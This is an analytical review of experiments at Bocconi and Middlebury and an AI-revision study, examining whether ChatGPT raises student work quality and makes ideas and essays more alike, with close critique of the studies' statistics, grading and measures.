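Bocconi sells hoodies, T-shirts and other goods with its name on them. Most buyers are current students and their families, and few of the university's 144,000 alumni buy anything. The students had to act as consultants and recommend, in about 180 words, how to make alumni more aware of the merchandise and get them to buy it.

The students were all first-years on the same introductory management course. Nobody told them about the experiment in advance, so they couldn't stay away because of it. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the conditions. Three classes (249 students) got neither ChatGPT nor the training, three (256) got only the training, three (197) got only ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and four (351) got both. About 90% of the students with access to ChatGPT said they used it.

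The paper dates the experiment to November 2025, but the trial's public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), gives 29 to 31 October.

The training was a game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. Worked examples and feedback taught students to trace a chain from cause to effect, explain why each link should work, and say when a claim would be wrong. The researchers call this last quality *falsifiability* and score it on a scale. Saying only that a strategy will increase sales gets the lowest score, while predicting that alumni purchases will rise 30% within six months, except among recent graduates on low salaries, gets the highest.

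The other students answered the same questions without the lessons or feedback. Just before the case, the trained students also got a reminder to use what they had learned. The experiment therefore shows what students do with a skill minutes after a lesson, when reminded to apply it, but they may not use it a month later.

### How the researchers assessed the answers

Twenty master's students, mostly in management, graded the answers after about three hours of training. Three of them read each answer without knowing which group it came from and scored it from 1 to 5 for awareness and for usage. The final score is the average.

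To get full marks on awareness, an answer needed many ways of reaching alumni, several memorable details (such as a collection for each graduation decade) and a way to spread the word further (such as alumni ambassadors). Full marks on usage required several ways to make buying easier, reasons for alumni to buy and ways to keep them coming back. A student who used all 180 words to argue for one new idea would have struggled to score well on either.

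The researchers also asked a marketing professor, the manager of the merchandise shop and a knowledgeable alumnus to solve the case. Each gave a recommendation in an interview, so they could not use a chatbot. The similarity between a student's answer and these recommendations is a second measure of quality, although an answer can resemble an expert's without being as good.

To measure variety, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 list the ideas in each answer. An idea had to be a recommendation a manager could act on, and supporting details and explanations did not count separately. The model did this 16 times per answer, sometimes with stricter or looser instructions, and the researchers kept any idea that appeared in at least two runs. In doubtful cases, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both had to agree that two runs had found the same idea.

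The average answer contained 6.8 ideas. One contained 28, which would leave about six words per idea in a 180-word answer, so the threshold may have been too low.

The researchers then embedded each idea using GPT-5.2's English wording instead of the student's own. This largely removed differences in style and let them compare English answers with Italian ones. It also means the distances between embeddings can't show whether ChatGPT users used the same phrases, as the writers with InstructGPT did.

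### Higher scores and no measured convergence

The effects in the table are adjusted for differences between the groups, such as admission scores. The effect of having both ChatGPT and the training is the sum of a row's three figures. GPT-5 scored the qualities in the last three rows from 1 to 5.

| Outcome | ChatGPT | Training | Extra effect of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from graders (1 to 5) | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.08 (not significant) |
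| Ideas per answer | +2.25 | +0.35 (borderline) | +0.69 (borderline) |
| Distance between ideas within an answer | +0.009 | +0.043 | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Distance from other students' ideas | −0.002 (not significant) | +0.018 | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Coherent logic | +0.21 | +0.07 (borderline) | +0.23 |
| Falsifiability | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.87 | +0.20 |
| Explanation of mechanisms | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.24 | +0.13 |

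ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.86 points, about 1.0 standard deviation of all the scores. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate a score of 2.09 without ChatGPT or training, which is the baseline of the adjusted regression. The simple averages were 2.24 with neither, 2.14 with training alone, 3.07 with ChatGPT alone, and 3.04 with both.

Students with both ChatGPT and training scored about as high as students with ChatGPT alone. Having ChatGPT did not stop them from using what they had just learned, since their ideas were as far from other students' ideas as those of students with training alone.

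Answers written with ChatGPT were also closer to the experts' recommendations. Similarity rose by 0.026 with the professor's recommendations, 0.028 with the shop manager's and 0.044 with the alumnus's, or between 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. About a third of each gain remained after the researchers accounted for the number and variety of ideas, the reasoning and the writing style.

This resemblance to the experts is a reason to doubt that diversity was entirely unaffected. Answers that move towards the same text usually become more alike, although they may also change in other ways that offset this. The researchers never compared students' whole answers with one another, only the ideas extracted from them, so the answers could have become more alike in emphasis or structure without affecting the measure.

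Graders agreed more about answers written with ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between graders. It was 0.28 with neither ChatGPT nor training, 0.32 with training alone, 0.53 with ChatGPT alone and 0.49 with both. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's answers were easier to judge because they resembled the experts' answers.

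Graders' agreement can also look higher when the answers differ more in quality. The brain-imaging paper *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, which uses the same statistic, explains that it rises when measurement errors shrink or when the things measured differ more. About 12% of the students who had ChatGPT but no training did not report using it. If their answers were much worse than their classmates', graders could easily have agreed on the difference. The higher agreement would then partly reflect a wider spread of scores, which is the opposite of levelling. The Bocconi paper gives the spread only for all students together, so we can't tell whether this happened.

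### Why the training didn't raise scores

The trained students explained their recommendations better and had more varied ideas, but they scored slightly lower than students with neither ChatGPT nor training. To find out why, Asirvatham and colleagues used a regression to relate each feature of an answer to its score while holding the other features constant. An answer whose ideas were one SD (0.038) further from other students' ideas scored about 0.30 points lower (0.038 × 7.94). An answer with one SD more variety among its own ideas scored about 0.19 points higher.

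Multiplying each effect of the training or of ChatGPT by the matching figure from this regression gives a rough idea of how it affected the score. The paper does not report these products.

| Feature of the answer | Points through training | Points through ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from other students' ideas | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Falsifiability | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Explanation of mechanisms | −0.05 | 0.00 |
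| Variety within the answer | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Number of ideas | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Coherent logic | +0.03 | +0.10 |

For the training, the losses slightly outweigh the gains, and the total is close to the measured effect of −0.11. The match is partly luck, because the regression and the main comparison control for different things, and it doesn't show that any one feature caused a higher or lower score. For ChatGPT, the number of ideas accounts for the largest share of the higher score. Moving closer to what other students wrote accounts for almost none of it, so convergence doesn't explain the rise in quality in this experiment.

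It makes sense that more falsifiable answers didn't earn higher grades. The rubric describes a perfect answer as one where alumni will certainly notice and remember the merchandise. A student who admits that the plan won't work for recent graduates gives the grader a reason to doubt this. And in a 180-word answer, explaining why or when a plan works leaves less room for other ways to reach alumni.

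The lower scores for unusual ideas are harder to interpret. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that graders penalised originality. Renda argues in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas* that the training worked and that the problem is an evaluation system built around predefined answers.

But an answer can be unusual because it misses the point. A student who proposes cheaper hoodies for current students will give an answer far from those of classmates who wrote about alumni, and will deserve a low score. Answers further from other students' were also less similar to all three experts' recommendations, by about 0.7 SD for each SD of distance. The experts did not grade anything, so a grader's dislike of originality can't explain this. Some of the unusual answers may have been weak, or the experts may have given conventional advice.

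Ratings of novelty would help separate these explanations. The registration lists novelty, feasibility and overall quality among the outcomes, each rated from 1 to 5, but the August 2026 paper doesn't report them. If the answers that graders found novel and feasible also scored lower for awareness and usage, the case against the rubric would be much stronger.

Even without those ratings, the result supports the view that part of the tradeoff comes from how people grade. A teacher who used this rubric would give the trained students no credit for their more varied ideas. The same students could score better next time by dropping their caveats and adding two more tactics.

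### How much convergence the result allows

The estimated effect of ChatGPT on the distance between a student's ideas and other students' ideas is −0.002 (standard error 0.002), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.006 to +0.002. This is weaker evidence against convergence than the narrow interval suggests, because the distance is measured across all students in the study, with or without ChatGPT, which hides about half of any convergence among those who had it.

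About 52% of the students had ChatGPT, so any fall in the distance among them would lower the pooled distance by about 52% as much. Distances between students with and without ChatGPT hardly matter, because the two groups are almost the same size and these distances affect both averages about equally. Dividing the lower limit of −0.006 by 0.52 gives −0.011, so the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.011 in the average distance between two students with ChatGPT. This calculation is not in the paper and is approximate because the published figures have only one significant digit.

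Whether 0.011 is small depends on how the researchers averaged the distances. The published averages suggest that they compared every idea in one answer with every idea in the other. Two answers with seven ideas each then give 49 distances. If both students recommend alumni ambassadors, one of those distances may be zero, but the other 48 are still between pairs such as ambassadors and discounts, or discounts and shipping.

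Even two identical answers would be far apart on this measure. Seven of the distances would be zero, and the other 42 would average about 0.60, the usual distance between ideas within an answer. The overall average would be 0.51, only about 0.11 below the average distance between students, which is 0.62.

If two students share one more identical idea, the average distance between their answers falls by about 0.62 ÷ 49, or 0.013. A fall of 0.011 would therefore mean that the average pair of students with ChatGPT shared almost one more idea out of seven, which a teacher reading the answers in a row would probably notice.

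The same averaging makes the benefit of the training less certain. Suppose untrained students each list seven marketing tactics, while trained students each list six tactics and a plan to test whether they work. Suppose also that two tactics are 0.6 apart on average, two test plans 0.3, and a tactic and a test plan 0.8. The ideas of two trained students would then be 0.64 apart on average, compared with 0.60 for two untrained students. With as many trained students as in the experiment, the difference in pooled distance would be about 0.02, close to the 0.018 the researchers found.

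In this example, the trained students have all added the same kind of idea. The average distance rises because such ideas are far from the marketing tactics, not because the students have become more original. The extraction should have excluded most conditions and explanations because they can't stand alone as recommendations, but it might have counted a proposal to run a pilot scheme. The training increased falsifiability more than anything else, so this explanation is worth testing.

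The researchers already have the data to match each idea to the most similar one in every other answer, or to count how many different ideas each group produced. They could also report the distances within each group separately.

### Thirteen classes instead of 1,053 students

The experiment has many students but few classes, and classmates' answers are not fully independent. With three classes in most groups, one unusual class could noticeably change a result. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that researchers should allow for dependence within groups whenever they assign groups instead of individuals to a treatment. They also warn against adjusting for larger groups than the design requires, because this makes results look less certain than they are.

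Asirvatham and colleagues did adjust their standard errors, but they first divided each class by native language and type of high school, then treated the resulting 50 small groups as independent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) advises against ever using groups smaller than those that researchers assigned to treatments, because doing so usually makes the standard errors too small. The power calculation in the registration had a similar flaw, because it assumed that the planned 800 students would be randomly assigned one by one.

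According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), assigning whole groups instead of individuals multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of people in a group and *r* measures how much people in the same group resemble one another. The paper's worked example uses an *r* of 0.05.

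A Bocconi class had 81 participants on average, so the same *r* would make the variance 5 times as large as for independent students. The 50 smaller groups had about 21 students each, which gives a factor of only 2. The correct standard errors would then be about 1.6 times the published ones (√(5 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.6). The true *r* may be higher or lower than 0.05 and may differ between outcomes.

ChatGPT's effect on the score would easily survive this correction, since 0.86 would still be more than six times its standard error. The training's effect on distance would probably survive too, but its small negative effect on the score would no longer be significant. Asirvatham and colleagues' adjusted regression shows a significant loss of 0.11 points from the training, although they write in the abstract of the discussion-paper version that neither treatment harms any outcome. That claim is easier to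 defend with the larger standard errors than with the published ones.

The finding of no convergence becomes less informative. The next table gives the largest convergence that would still fit the data. The last two rows assume that only the 197 students with ChatGPT and no training moved closer to one another, perhaps because the training prevented this among the rest. Those 197 students made up 19% of the sample, so the pooled distance would reflect even less of the change.

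| Who converges | Standard error | Largest fall in distance | Extra shared ideas per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with ChatGPT | As published | 0.011 | 0.9 |
| Everyone with ChatGPT | 1.6 times larger | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| Only those without training | As published | 0.032 | 2.4 |
| Only those without training | 1.6 times larger | 0.044 | 3.4 |

The newer meta-analysis, by de Rooij and Biskjaer, found an average loss of diversity of 0.33 SD. The SD in this experiment was 0.038, so the same loss here would be about 0.013. The published standard error just rules out a loss of that size if all students with ChatGPT converged, but the other rows do not. The earlier meta-analysis put the loss at 0.86 SD, or about 0.033 here, which the first two rows rule out clearly and the third only barely. The Bocconi result is therefore good evidence against a large, general convergence of ideas, but not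 against the smaller average loss in the newer meta-analysis.

Using the 13 classes as the groups would not fully solve the problem. *Cluster-Robust Inference* notes that the usual formulas also give standard errors that are too small when there are few groups. A more direct check is to recalculate the effect for every way the classes could have been randomly assigned, then see how often an effect as large as the observed one appears. Two degree programmes supplied one class to each of the four conditions, and a third did the same but supplied an extra class to the combined condition. A computer could try all 34,560 possible assignments.

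### OpenAI's role and what students did with ChatGPT

Renda describes the study as a collaboration between Bocconi and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Of the 12 authors, two list OpenAI as their employer, a third worked there while contributing to the study, and a fourth was a paid contractor. These ties don't justify dismissing the higher scores, because the graders were Bocconi students who didn't know which group each answer came from.

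The other measures depend more on OpenAI's models, which scored the reasoning, extracted the ideas and produced the embeddings. Claude only helped settle doubtful matches. A model might, for instance, rate an answer's logic as more coherent when the answer resembles the model's own writing. Repeating the analysis with other companies' models, or with human readers for a sample of the answers, would show whether relying on OpenAI's models affected the results.

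OpenAI's summary also makes a stronger claim than the paper does about how students worked. OpenAI writes that they did not simply hand over the assignment, because they still had to choose what to ask, judge the replies and decide what to submit. But a student could fit that description by pasting in the case and accepting the first answer. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students learned what they wrote or just got it from ChatGPT.

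The evidence that the combined group's ideas stayed varied suggests that those students contributed something of their own. They could have thought of recommendations themselves, or told ChatGPT to follow the reasoning steps from the game. Both approaches would produce similar answers, but only the first would mean that students had done the thinking the training was meant to teach.

The researchers invited students to share their conversations with ChatGPT, and the registration lists measures of ChatGPT use among the outcomes, but the paper reports only how many students said they had used it. An analysis of the conversations could show how many students asked for a complete recommendation, and whether their ideas were more alike than those of students who asked for criticism of a draft.

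## Analytical essays at Middlebury College

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont, about a fifth as many as in the Bocconi study. They compared essays only with others on the same question and under the same condition, whereas the Bocconi researchers compared each student's ideas with those of everyone in the study. They also analysed the students' ChatGPT conversations, while the Bocconi researchers didn't analyse what students asked ChatGPT.

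Access to AI raised the quality of the essays and left their average similarity almost unchanged. But most of the improvement came from the roughly one quarter of students with access who had ChatGPT do at least some of the writing. Those students' essays could have become extremely alike without much changing the average over everyone.

### Learning and writing in 35 minutes

In spring 2025, students signed up for "a study on learning" without knowing that it involved AI. They were randomly assigned to one of two computer labs, and students in one lab, also chosen at random, could use AI. Students also got a random topic that most knew little about: blockchain (the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin), carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing.

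The students had 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an analytical essay of about 500 words, working as they would on a college assignment. Everyone received an introductory text of about 1,300 words on their topic and could search the web. One group also had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. Better essays earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later, 205 students came back for a longer test and a 20-minute essay on a second question about the same topic, with no AI or other resources.

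Three or four people with a master's degree or doctorate graded each essay from 0 to 10 without knowing who had access to AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also graded it, and the final score is the average of the human and AI marks. The rubric covers accuracy, evidence, relevance, organisation and style, but not originality. Human graders had a better chance of a bonus if their scores were close to those of others grading the same essays, which gave them a reason to avoid unusual judgements.

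### Better essays and little change in similarity

The table gives the effect of having access to AI, whether or not students used it.

| Outcome | Average without access | Effect of access | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay: overall quality | 5.50 | +0.45 | 0.20 |
| First essay: similarity to others | 0.788 | +0.003 | 0.007 |
| First essay: text that a detector judged AI-written | 6.6% | +22.2 points | 4.8 points |
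| Unaided essay: overall quality | 4.47 | +0.33 (borderline) | 0.19 |
| Unaided essay: similarity to others | 0.753 | 0.000 | 0.016 |

The quality gain in the first essay was 0.34 SD. Organisation, style and accuracy improved most, by about 0.3 SD each. Students with access also scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in similarity runs from about −0.011 to +0.017. Average similarity was 0.79 between essays on the same question and 0.72 between essays on different questions about the same topic, so a rise of 0.017 would be about a quarter of that gap. It would reduce the average distance between essays by 8%, from 0.212 to 0.195. One AI idea reduced the distance between Doshi and Hauser's short stories by about the same percentage, although the two studies used different encoders.

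The standard error implies an SD of about 0.05, so the upper limit is roughly 0.33 SD, which is the average loss of diversity in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis. The experiment therefore can't clearly rule out a loss of that size.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each pair of essays counts towards two students' averages. With about 18 essays per question in each condition, one unusual essay might lower its own average by 0.17 and each of the other 17 averages by 0.01. Half of its influence is spread across other students, which the usual formula for standard errors doesn't account for. The correct standard error could be up to twice the published one, which would widen the interval to between −0.024 and +0.030. Even the wider interval excludes the 0.86 SD loss from the earlier meta-analysis.

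### Three versions of the results

Contractor and Reyes released three versions of the paper in 2026, all based on the same experiment.

| Version | Quality of first essay | Similarity | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Small, not significant | Slightly lower, not significant | +9.4 points |
| July | +0.17 SD, not significant | +0.001 | +12.3 points |
| October | +0.34 SD | +0.003 | +22.2 points |

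In March, Contractor and Reyes wrote in the abstract that graders rated the AI group's essays higher, but in the main text they reported no measurable effect on quality. In July, they described essay quality as largely unchanged while students had AI. They first reported a significant gain in the October version.

The measurement changed in several ways. The AI grader was Claude Opus in March and Claude Fable 5.1 in October. The October analysis leaves out 23 human graders who failed a comprehension check and uses version 4 of the AI detector Pangram. Between July and October, the average score of essays written without AI access fell from 6.19 to 5.50.

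The October figures are the ones to use, but the size of the quality gain depends on how the essays are graded. The finding on similarity is more consistent, since the change is close to zero in all three versions.

### Explanations and delegation

About 70% of the students with access to the ChatGPT account used it. A research assistant read their conversations and judged whether ChatGPT had worked with the student, for instance by explaining a concept, or had done the work for them (delegation). The next table compares the students who used ChatGPT with the group that had no access. It excludes two students whose conversations were all off-topic.

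| Use of ChatGPT | Students | AI-written text | Quality of first essay | Quality of unaided essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations or comments only | 46 | 21% | +0.09 SD (not significant) | +0.23 SD (not significant) |
| Both | 20 | 57% | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD (not significant) |
| Delegation only | 7 | 86% | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD (not significant) |

The 27 students who delegated at least some of the work account for almost nine-tenths of the improvement in the first essay, based on multiplying each group's gain by its size. This estimate is rough because students chose how to use ChatGPT. The seven who only delegated had answered 43% of the questions correctly on a test before the session, compared with 27% for those who only asked for explanations. They might have written better essays anyway, though probably not by 1.5 standard deviations. Their advantage had disappeared a week later,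 when everyone wrote alone.

The two kinds of use are also hard to separate. Contractor and Reyes give as an example of explanation a conversation in which a student writing about CRISPR asked ChatGPT what the main technical challenges were, which mattered most and how to overcome it. Those requests cover most of the essay question, which also asks how that challenge relates to the others. ChatGPT gave reasons for putting "off-target effects", meaning edits in the wrong place, first. After such a conversation, a student could write every sentence of the essay and still have taken the main argument from ChatGPT. Essays by students who only asked for explanations could therefore become more alike too.

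Claude Fable 5.1 labelled the same conversations as a check. It put 18 students in the delegation-only group instead of 7, and 17 in the group that did both.

### How the average could hide convergence

If delegation makes essays alike, the effect should be strongest in pairs where both students delegated. The research assistant labeled 27 of the 107 students with access (25%) as having delegated, so both students delegated in only about 6% of the pairs.

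If all 27 had handed in the same essay, word for word, on each question, and that essay was as similar to everyone else's as a normal one, similarity within those pairs would rise from 0.788 to 1. The average for the whole group would rise by only 0.06 × 0.212, or about 0.013, which is inside both confidence intervals. With Claude's labels, 35 students delegated and they form about 10% of the pairs, so identical essays would raise the average by about 0.022, which is inside only the wider interval.

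The quality gain came mainly from a small group of students, while the similarity figure mostly reflects everyone else, so the experiment doesn't show that the essays of the students who improved most stayed as varied. If ChatGPT's essays were close to what students typically write, pairs in which only one student delegated the writing would also become more alike, and convergence would be easier to detect. If its essays were unusual, those pairs would become less alike, making convergence even harder to detect.

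Contractor and Reyes also estimate the effect of using AI on similarity at +0.004 (standard error 0.010). Their method scales up the effect of access according to the share of students who used AI because they had access. That works for a student's own test score but not for similarity, because both students used AI in only about 49% of pairs. If only those pairs changed, similarity among users could have risen by as much as 0.035 (the upper limit of 0.017 divided by 0.49), about half the gap between essays on the same question and essays on different ones.

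Padmakumar and He found that essays became more alike when InstructGPT wrote 32% of the text. At Middlebury, the detector classified a similar share of the AI group's text, about 29%, as AI-written. The results may differ partly because much of the AI text at Middlebury was in a minority of essays, so there were fewer pairs in which both essays had a lot of it.

Neither the main results nor the appendix reports similarity by type of use, which would be a direct check. The seven students who only delegated are too few for this, because with six questions, only three or four pairs of them would have answered the same one. All 27 would form about 58 such pairs, enough for a rough comparison. Researchers could also have GPT-4o answer each question many times and measure how close the students' essays are to its answers.

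### Why more students might delegate elsewhere

Contractor and Reyes use a mathematical model to explain when a student delegates. The student cares about knowledge and essay quality but dislikes effort. In a simple version, research effort *r* and writing effort *w* produce *r* + *w* units of knowledge. The essay's quality is *w* plus that knowledge, and effort lowers the student's payoff by (*r*² + *w*²)/2.

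A student working alone does best with *r* = 2 and *w* = 3, which gives 5 units of knowledge and an essay worth 8. Subtracting 6.5 for effort leaves a net benefit of 6.5. If AI writes the essay, the student's effort no longer improves it, and the student does best with *r* = *w* = 1. Knowledge falls to 2 and the deduction for effort falls to 1, so the net benefit is 1 plus the quality of the AI's essay. The student will therefore delegate once the AI's essay is worth 5.5, although their own would have been worth 8.

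An AI essay worth 3.5 is enough to justify delegating if the time saved is worth another 2. Students in the lab had little else to do with spare time, but a student with three other deadlines can use it. If half of a class delegated instead of a quarter, both students would have delegated in about 25% of pairs instead of 6%. Convergence that this experiment could have missed would then be much easier to see.

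### How open the questions were

Contractor and Reyes suggest that the essays in their study stayed varied because the questions were open-ended and had many valid answers. They contrast this task with customer support and brainstorming, where other researchers found that AI made work more alike.

The explanation is not very convincing. One carbon-capture question asks which of three barriers (technical, economic or political) is most critical, and a CRISPR question asks which of three listed challenges to address first. These questions leave less room for variety than a request for a new toy or an adventure story, and AI made answers to both of those requests more alike.

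The opposite explanation, that the task was so narrow that the essays were already similar without AI, seems at least as plausible. All students with the same topic had the same introductory text and had to draw on it for two of the six questions. Essays written without AI access were on average more similar to that text (0.814) than to each other (0.788). If the reading already supplied most of the students' points, ChatGPT had less room to make their essays more alike. Access to AI didn't measurably change how closely essays followed the reading.

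Embeddings may also miss differences in the positions students take, which matter most here. An essay that ranks cost first and one that ranks policy first will both discuss cost, policy and technology, so they can score as very similar. Counting how many students took each position would be more informative. In one delegated conversation, for instance, ChatGPT wrote an essay naming supply chains and healthcare as the most promising uses of blockchain. If many more students with AI than without it made that choice, their arguments would be more alike even if average similarity hardly changed.

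### Unaided essays a week later

Students who learn from the same chatbot might remember the same examples and use them later. The second essay is a good test of this because students wrote it alone (the detector classified almost none of the text as AI-written). The question was also new, so students couldn't repeat their first essay, as some participants in the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* study may have done.

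Students who had previously had access to AI wrote somewhat better essays (by 0.24 SD), though the evidence is borderline. The clearest improvement was in their use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD). Their essays were no more alike on average, which is mildly reassuring, since shared examples could easily have made convergence last.

But the confidence interval for similarity runs from about −0.03 to +0.03, and allowing for the double counting of pairs would widen it. The result is therefore consistent with a lasting rise nearly half as large as the gap between essays on the same question and essays on different ones. One 35-minute session is also little exposure compared with a term in which students ask the same chatbot about every reading.

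## School essays revised by AI under three instructions

At Middlebury College, only 27 students had ChatGPT do any of their writing, too few to show clearly whether delegation makes essays more alike. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita and colleagues studied complete delegation by having an AI model revise 1,375 school essays under three instructions and comparing the scores before and after.

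The revised essays scored much higher, and their scores on some features were much closer together. The researchers call this a quality-homogenisation tradeoff. But closer scores are mainly evidence that the essays became more even in quality, not that their content became more alike.

### The instructions and the scores

Middle and high school students wrote the original essays, using sources that came with the assignment. Of these essays, 707 are about the advantages of limiting car use and 668 are about whether the US Electoral College works. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revised each one separately under each of these instructions:

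- *Improve*: improve the essay, keeping the topic and general direction.
- *Strengthen*: strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs more logically, while keeping the student's perspective and main arguments.
- *Rewrite*: rewrite the essay "in your own way", restructuring it completely if necessary.

The same model also wrote 1,375 essays from the assignment alone. The larger GPT-5 then scored each of the 6,875 essays three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

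Quality is scored from 1 to 6 and the other features from 1 to 5. *Argument depth* is the number of steps of reasoning between claims and evidence, and *cohesion* is how well sentences and paragraphs connect. *Structural originality* is how far an essay departs from standard structures, so an essay with an unusual opinion could still score low if it had the usual five paragraphs. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

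| Feature | Original | Improve | Strengthen | Rewrite | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.69 (0.47) | 4.55 (0.44) | 4.23 (0.35) | 4.74 (0.38) | 4.34 (0.41) |
| Cohesion | 2.64 (0.47) | 4.09 (0.22) | 3.99 (0.26) | 4.15 (0.26) | 4.11 (0.30) |
| Structural originality | 1.51 (0.49) | 1.74 (0.39) | 2.28 (0.41) | 1.87 (0.34) | 2.01 (0.11) |
| Argument depth | 2.13 (0.27) | 3.04 (0.20) | 3.36 (0.37) | 3.05 (0.19) | 3.37 (0.35) |
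| Range of perspectives | 1.62 (0.51) | 1.97 (0.58) | 3.43 (0.52) | 2.07 (0.62) | 2.51 (0.58) |
| Movement between general claims and examples | 2.84 (0.39) | 3.37 (0.45) | 3.53 (0.46) | 3.37 (0.44) | 3.76 (0.35) |

### The homogenisation index

Inoshita and colleagues measure spread by the *variance*, which is the standard deviation squared. Their *homogenisation index* is one minus the ratio of the revised essays' variance to the originals'. It is 0 if the variance stays the same, 1 if all variation disappears, and negative if the revised scores are more spread out.

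Under *improve*, the standard deviation for cohesion fell from 0.47 to 0.22, a drop of 53%. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, fell from 0.221 to 0.048. The index is 1 − 0.048 ÷ 0.221, or 0.78, which means 78% of the variance disappeared. This percentage is larger than the drop in standard deviation because squaring exaggerates the change.

| Feature | Improve | Strengthen | Rewrite |
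|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Structural originality | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Argument depth | 0.47 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| Range of perspectives | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| Movement between general claims and examples | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

Variance fell by 68 to 78% for cohesion and by 29 to 52% for structural originality, but didn't fall for the range of perspectives under any instruction. Argument depth became less varied under the two vague instructions and more varied under the specific one. These patterns were similar for both topics, except that perspectives became more varied only in the Electoral College essays. The last feature in the table became more varied in the essays about cars and slightly less varied in the Electoral College essays.

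The researchers conclude that homogenisation depends on the feature measured and the instruction given, and is not inherent in AI. Their index excludes overall quality, but the same calculation gives 0.12 for *improve*, 0.45 for *strengthen* and 0.35 for *rewrite*, so quality scores also became more alike.

### How revision erased differences in cohesion

The next table divides the original essays into thirds by cohesion and follows them through the *improve* revision. (The groups can't be exactly equal in size, because the overall average would then be 2.83 instead of 2.64. Many essays probably had tied scores.)

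| Original cohesion | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 2.09 | 4.07 | +1.98 |
| Middle third | 2.92 | 4.09 | +1.17 |
| Highest third | 3.49 | 4.12 | +0.63 |

All three groups ended up at almost the same level. The average rose, and the gap between the top and bottom thirds shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05 because the weakest essays had the most room to improve.

The students' own differences shrank even more than the index suggests. About 22% of the variance remained, but very little of it came from the originals. A one-point lead in the original shrank to about 0.04 points after revision (0.05 ÷ 1.40). Together with the standard deviations, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 between an essay's scores before and after revision. The original score therefore explains less than 1% of the variation among revised essays, and a teacher who saw only the revisions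 would learn almost nothing about which students can write a cohesive essay.

The average score for structural originality fell from 2.86 to 2.05 among the 34 most original essays and rose from 1.00 to 1.72 among the 505 with the lowest possible score. Extreme scores tend to move towards the middle after any change, but that tendency alone does not easily explain a fall of 0.81 points while the overall average was rising.

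Inoshita and colleagues suggest that the model moves every essay towards target scores of about 4 for cohesion, 3 for argument depth and 2 for structural originality. All three targets are whole numbers, which may reflect the scoring more than the revisions.

### Whole-number scores and argument depth

GPT-5 apparently scored in whole numbers, since the largest disagreements the paper reports between GPT-5's three scores for an essay are what scores of 1, 1 and 2, or 1, 2 and 3, would produce. If so, the variance in scores across essays depends heavily on how close the average is to a whole number. If most essays deserve about 3.0, nearly all get a 3 and the variance is tiny. If they deserve about 3.4, many get a 3 and many get a 4, so the variance is much larger even if the essays differ no more from one another.

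This could explain the reversal on argument depth, which the researchers call their most novel finding. Suppose every original essay scores 2 or 3, and every revised essay scores 3 or 4. The published averages then determine how many essays in each group get the higher score, and therefore the variance and the index.

| Essays | Average | Share with the higher score | Variance | Index | Published index |
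|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.13 | 13% | 0.113 | | |
| Improve | 3.04 | 4% | 0.038 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Strengthen | 3.36 | 36% | 0.230 | −1.04 | −0.89 |
| Rewrite | 3.05 | 5% | 0.048 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The averages alone can reproduce the pattern. Averaging three scores per essay reduces the effect of rounding, which may be why the published figures are less extreme. Arguments may have become more varied under *strengthen*, but a shift in the average could change the index in the same way.

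The researchers' explanation is that a specific instruction forces the AI to respond to what each student wrote. But the essays that GPT-5-mini wrote alone, with no student writing to respond to, had almost the same average and spread for argument depth (3.37 and 0.35) as the *strengthen* essays (3.36 and 0.37).

The instructions differed in content as well as specificity. *Strengthen* asked for counterarguments, which helps explain the rise in the range of perspectives from 1.62 to 3.43. It also produced longer essays, averaging 5,111 characters compared with 2,865 for *improve*. An equally specific instruction to write five paragraphs with one example each might well have made the essays more uniform.

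Avoiding the ends of a scale can also distort the variance. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 US school essays, some of them about car-free cities. All the models avoided extreme scores. On average, they gave 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that human raters had scored 1.

GPT-5 was not among these models, but if it behaves similarly, about 4 may be close to the highest cohesion score it normally gives. Good essays would then get similar scores even if some were better. The human scores in that study had a standard deviation of about 1.06 on a six-point scale, more than twice the 0.47 for GPT-5's quality scores on the original essays here. The two studies used different essays, but a spread this narrow would inflate the reported quality gains of 3.8 to 4.8 SD.

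Structural originality has the opposite problem, because 505 of the original essays already had the lowest possible score. Any differences among them didn't show in the scores before revision, so the index may understate the loss of variety.

### Similar scores and similar content

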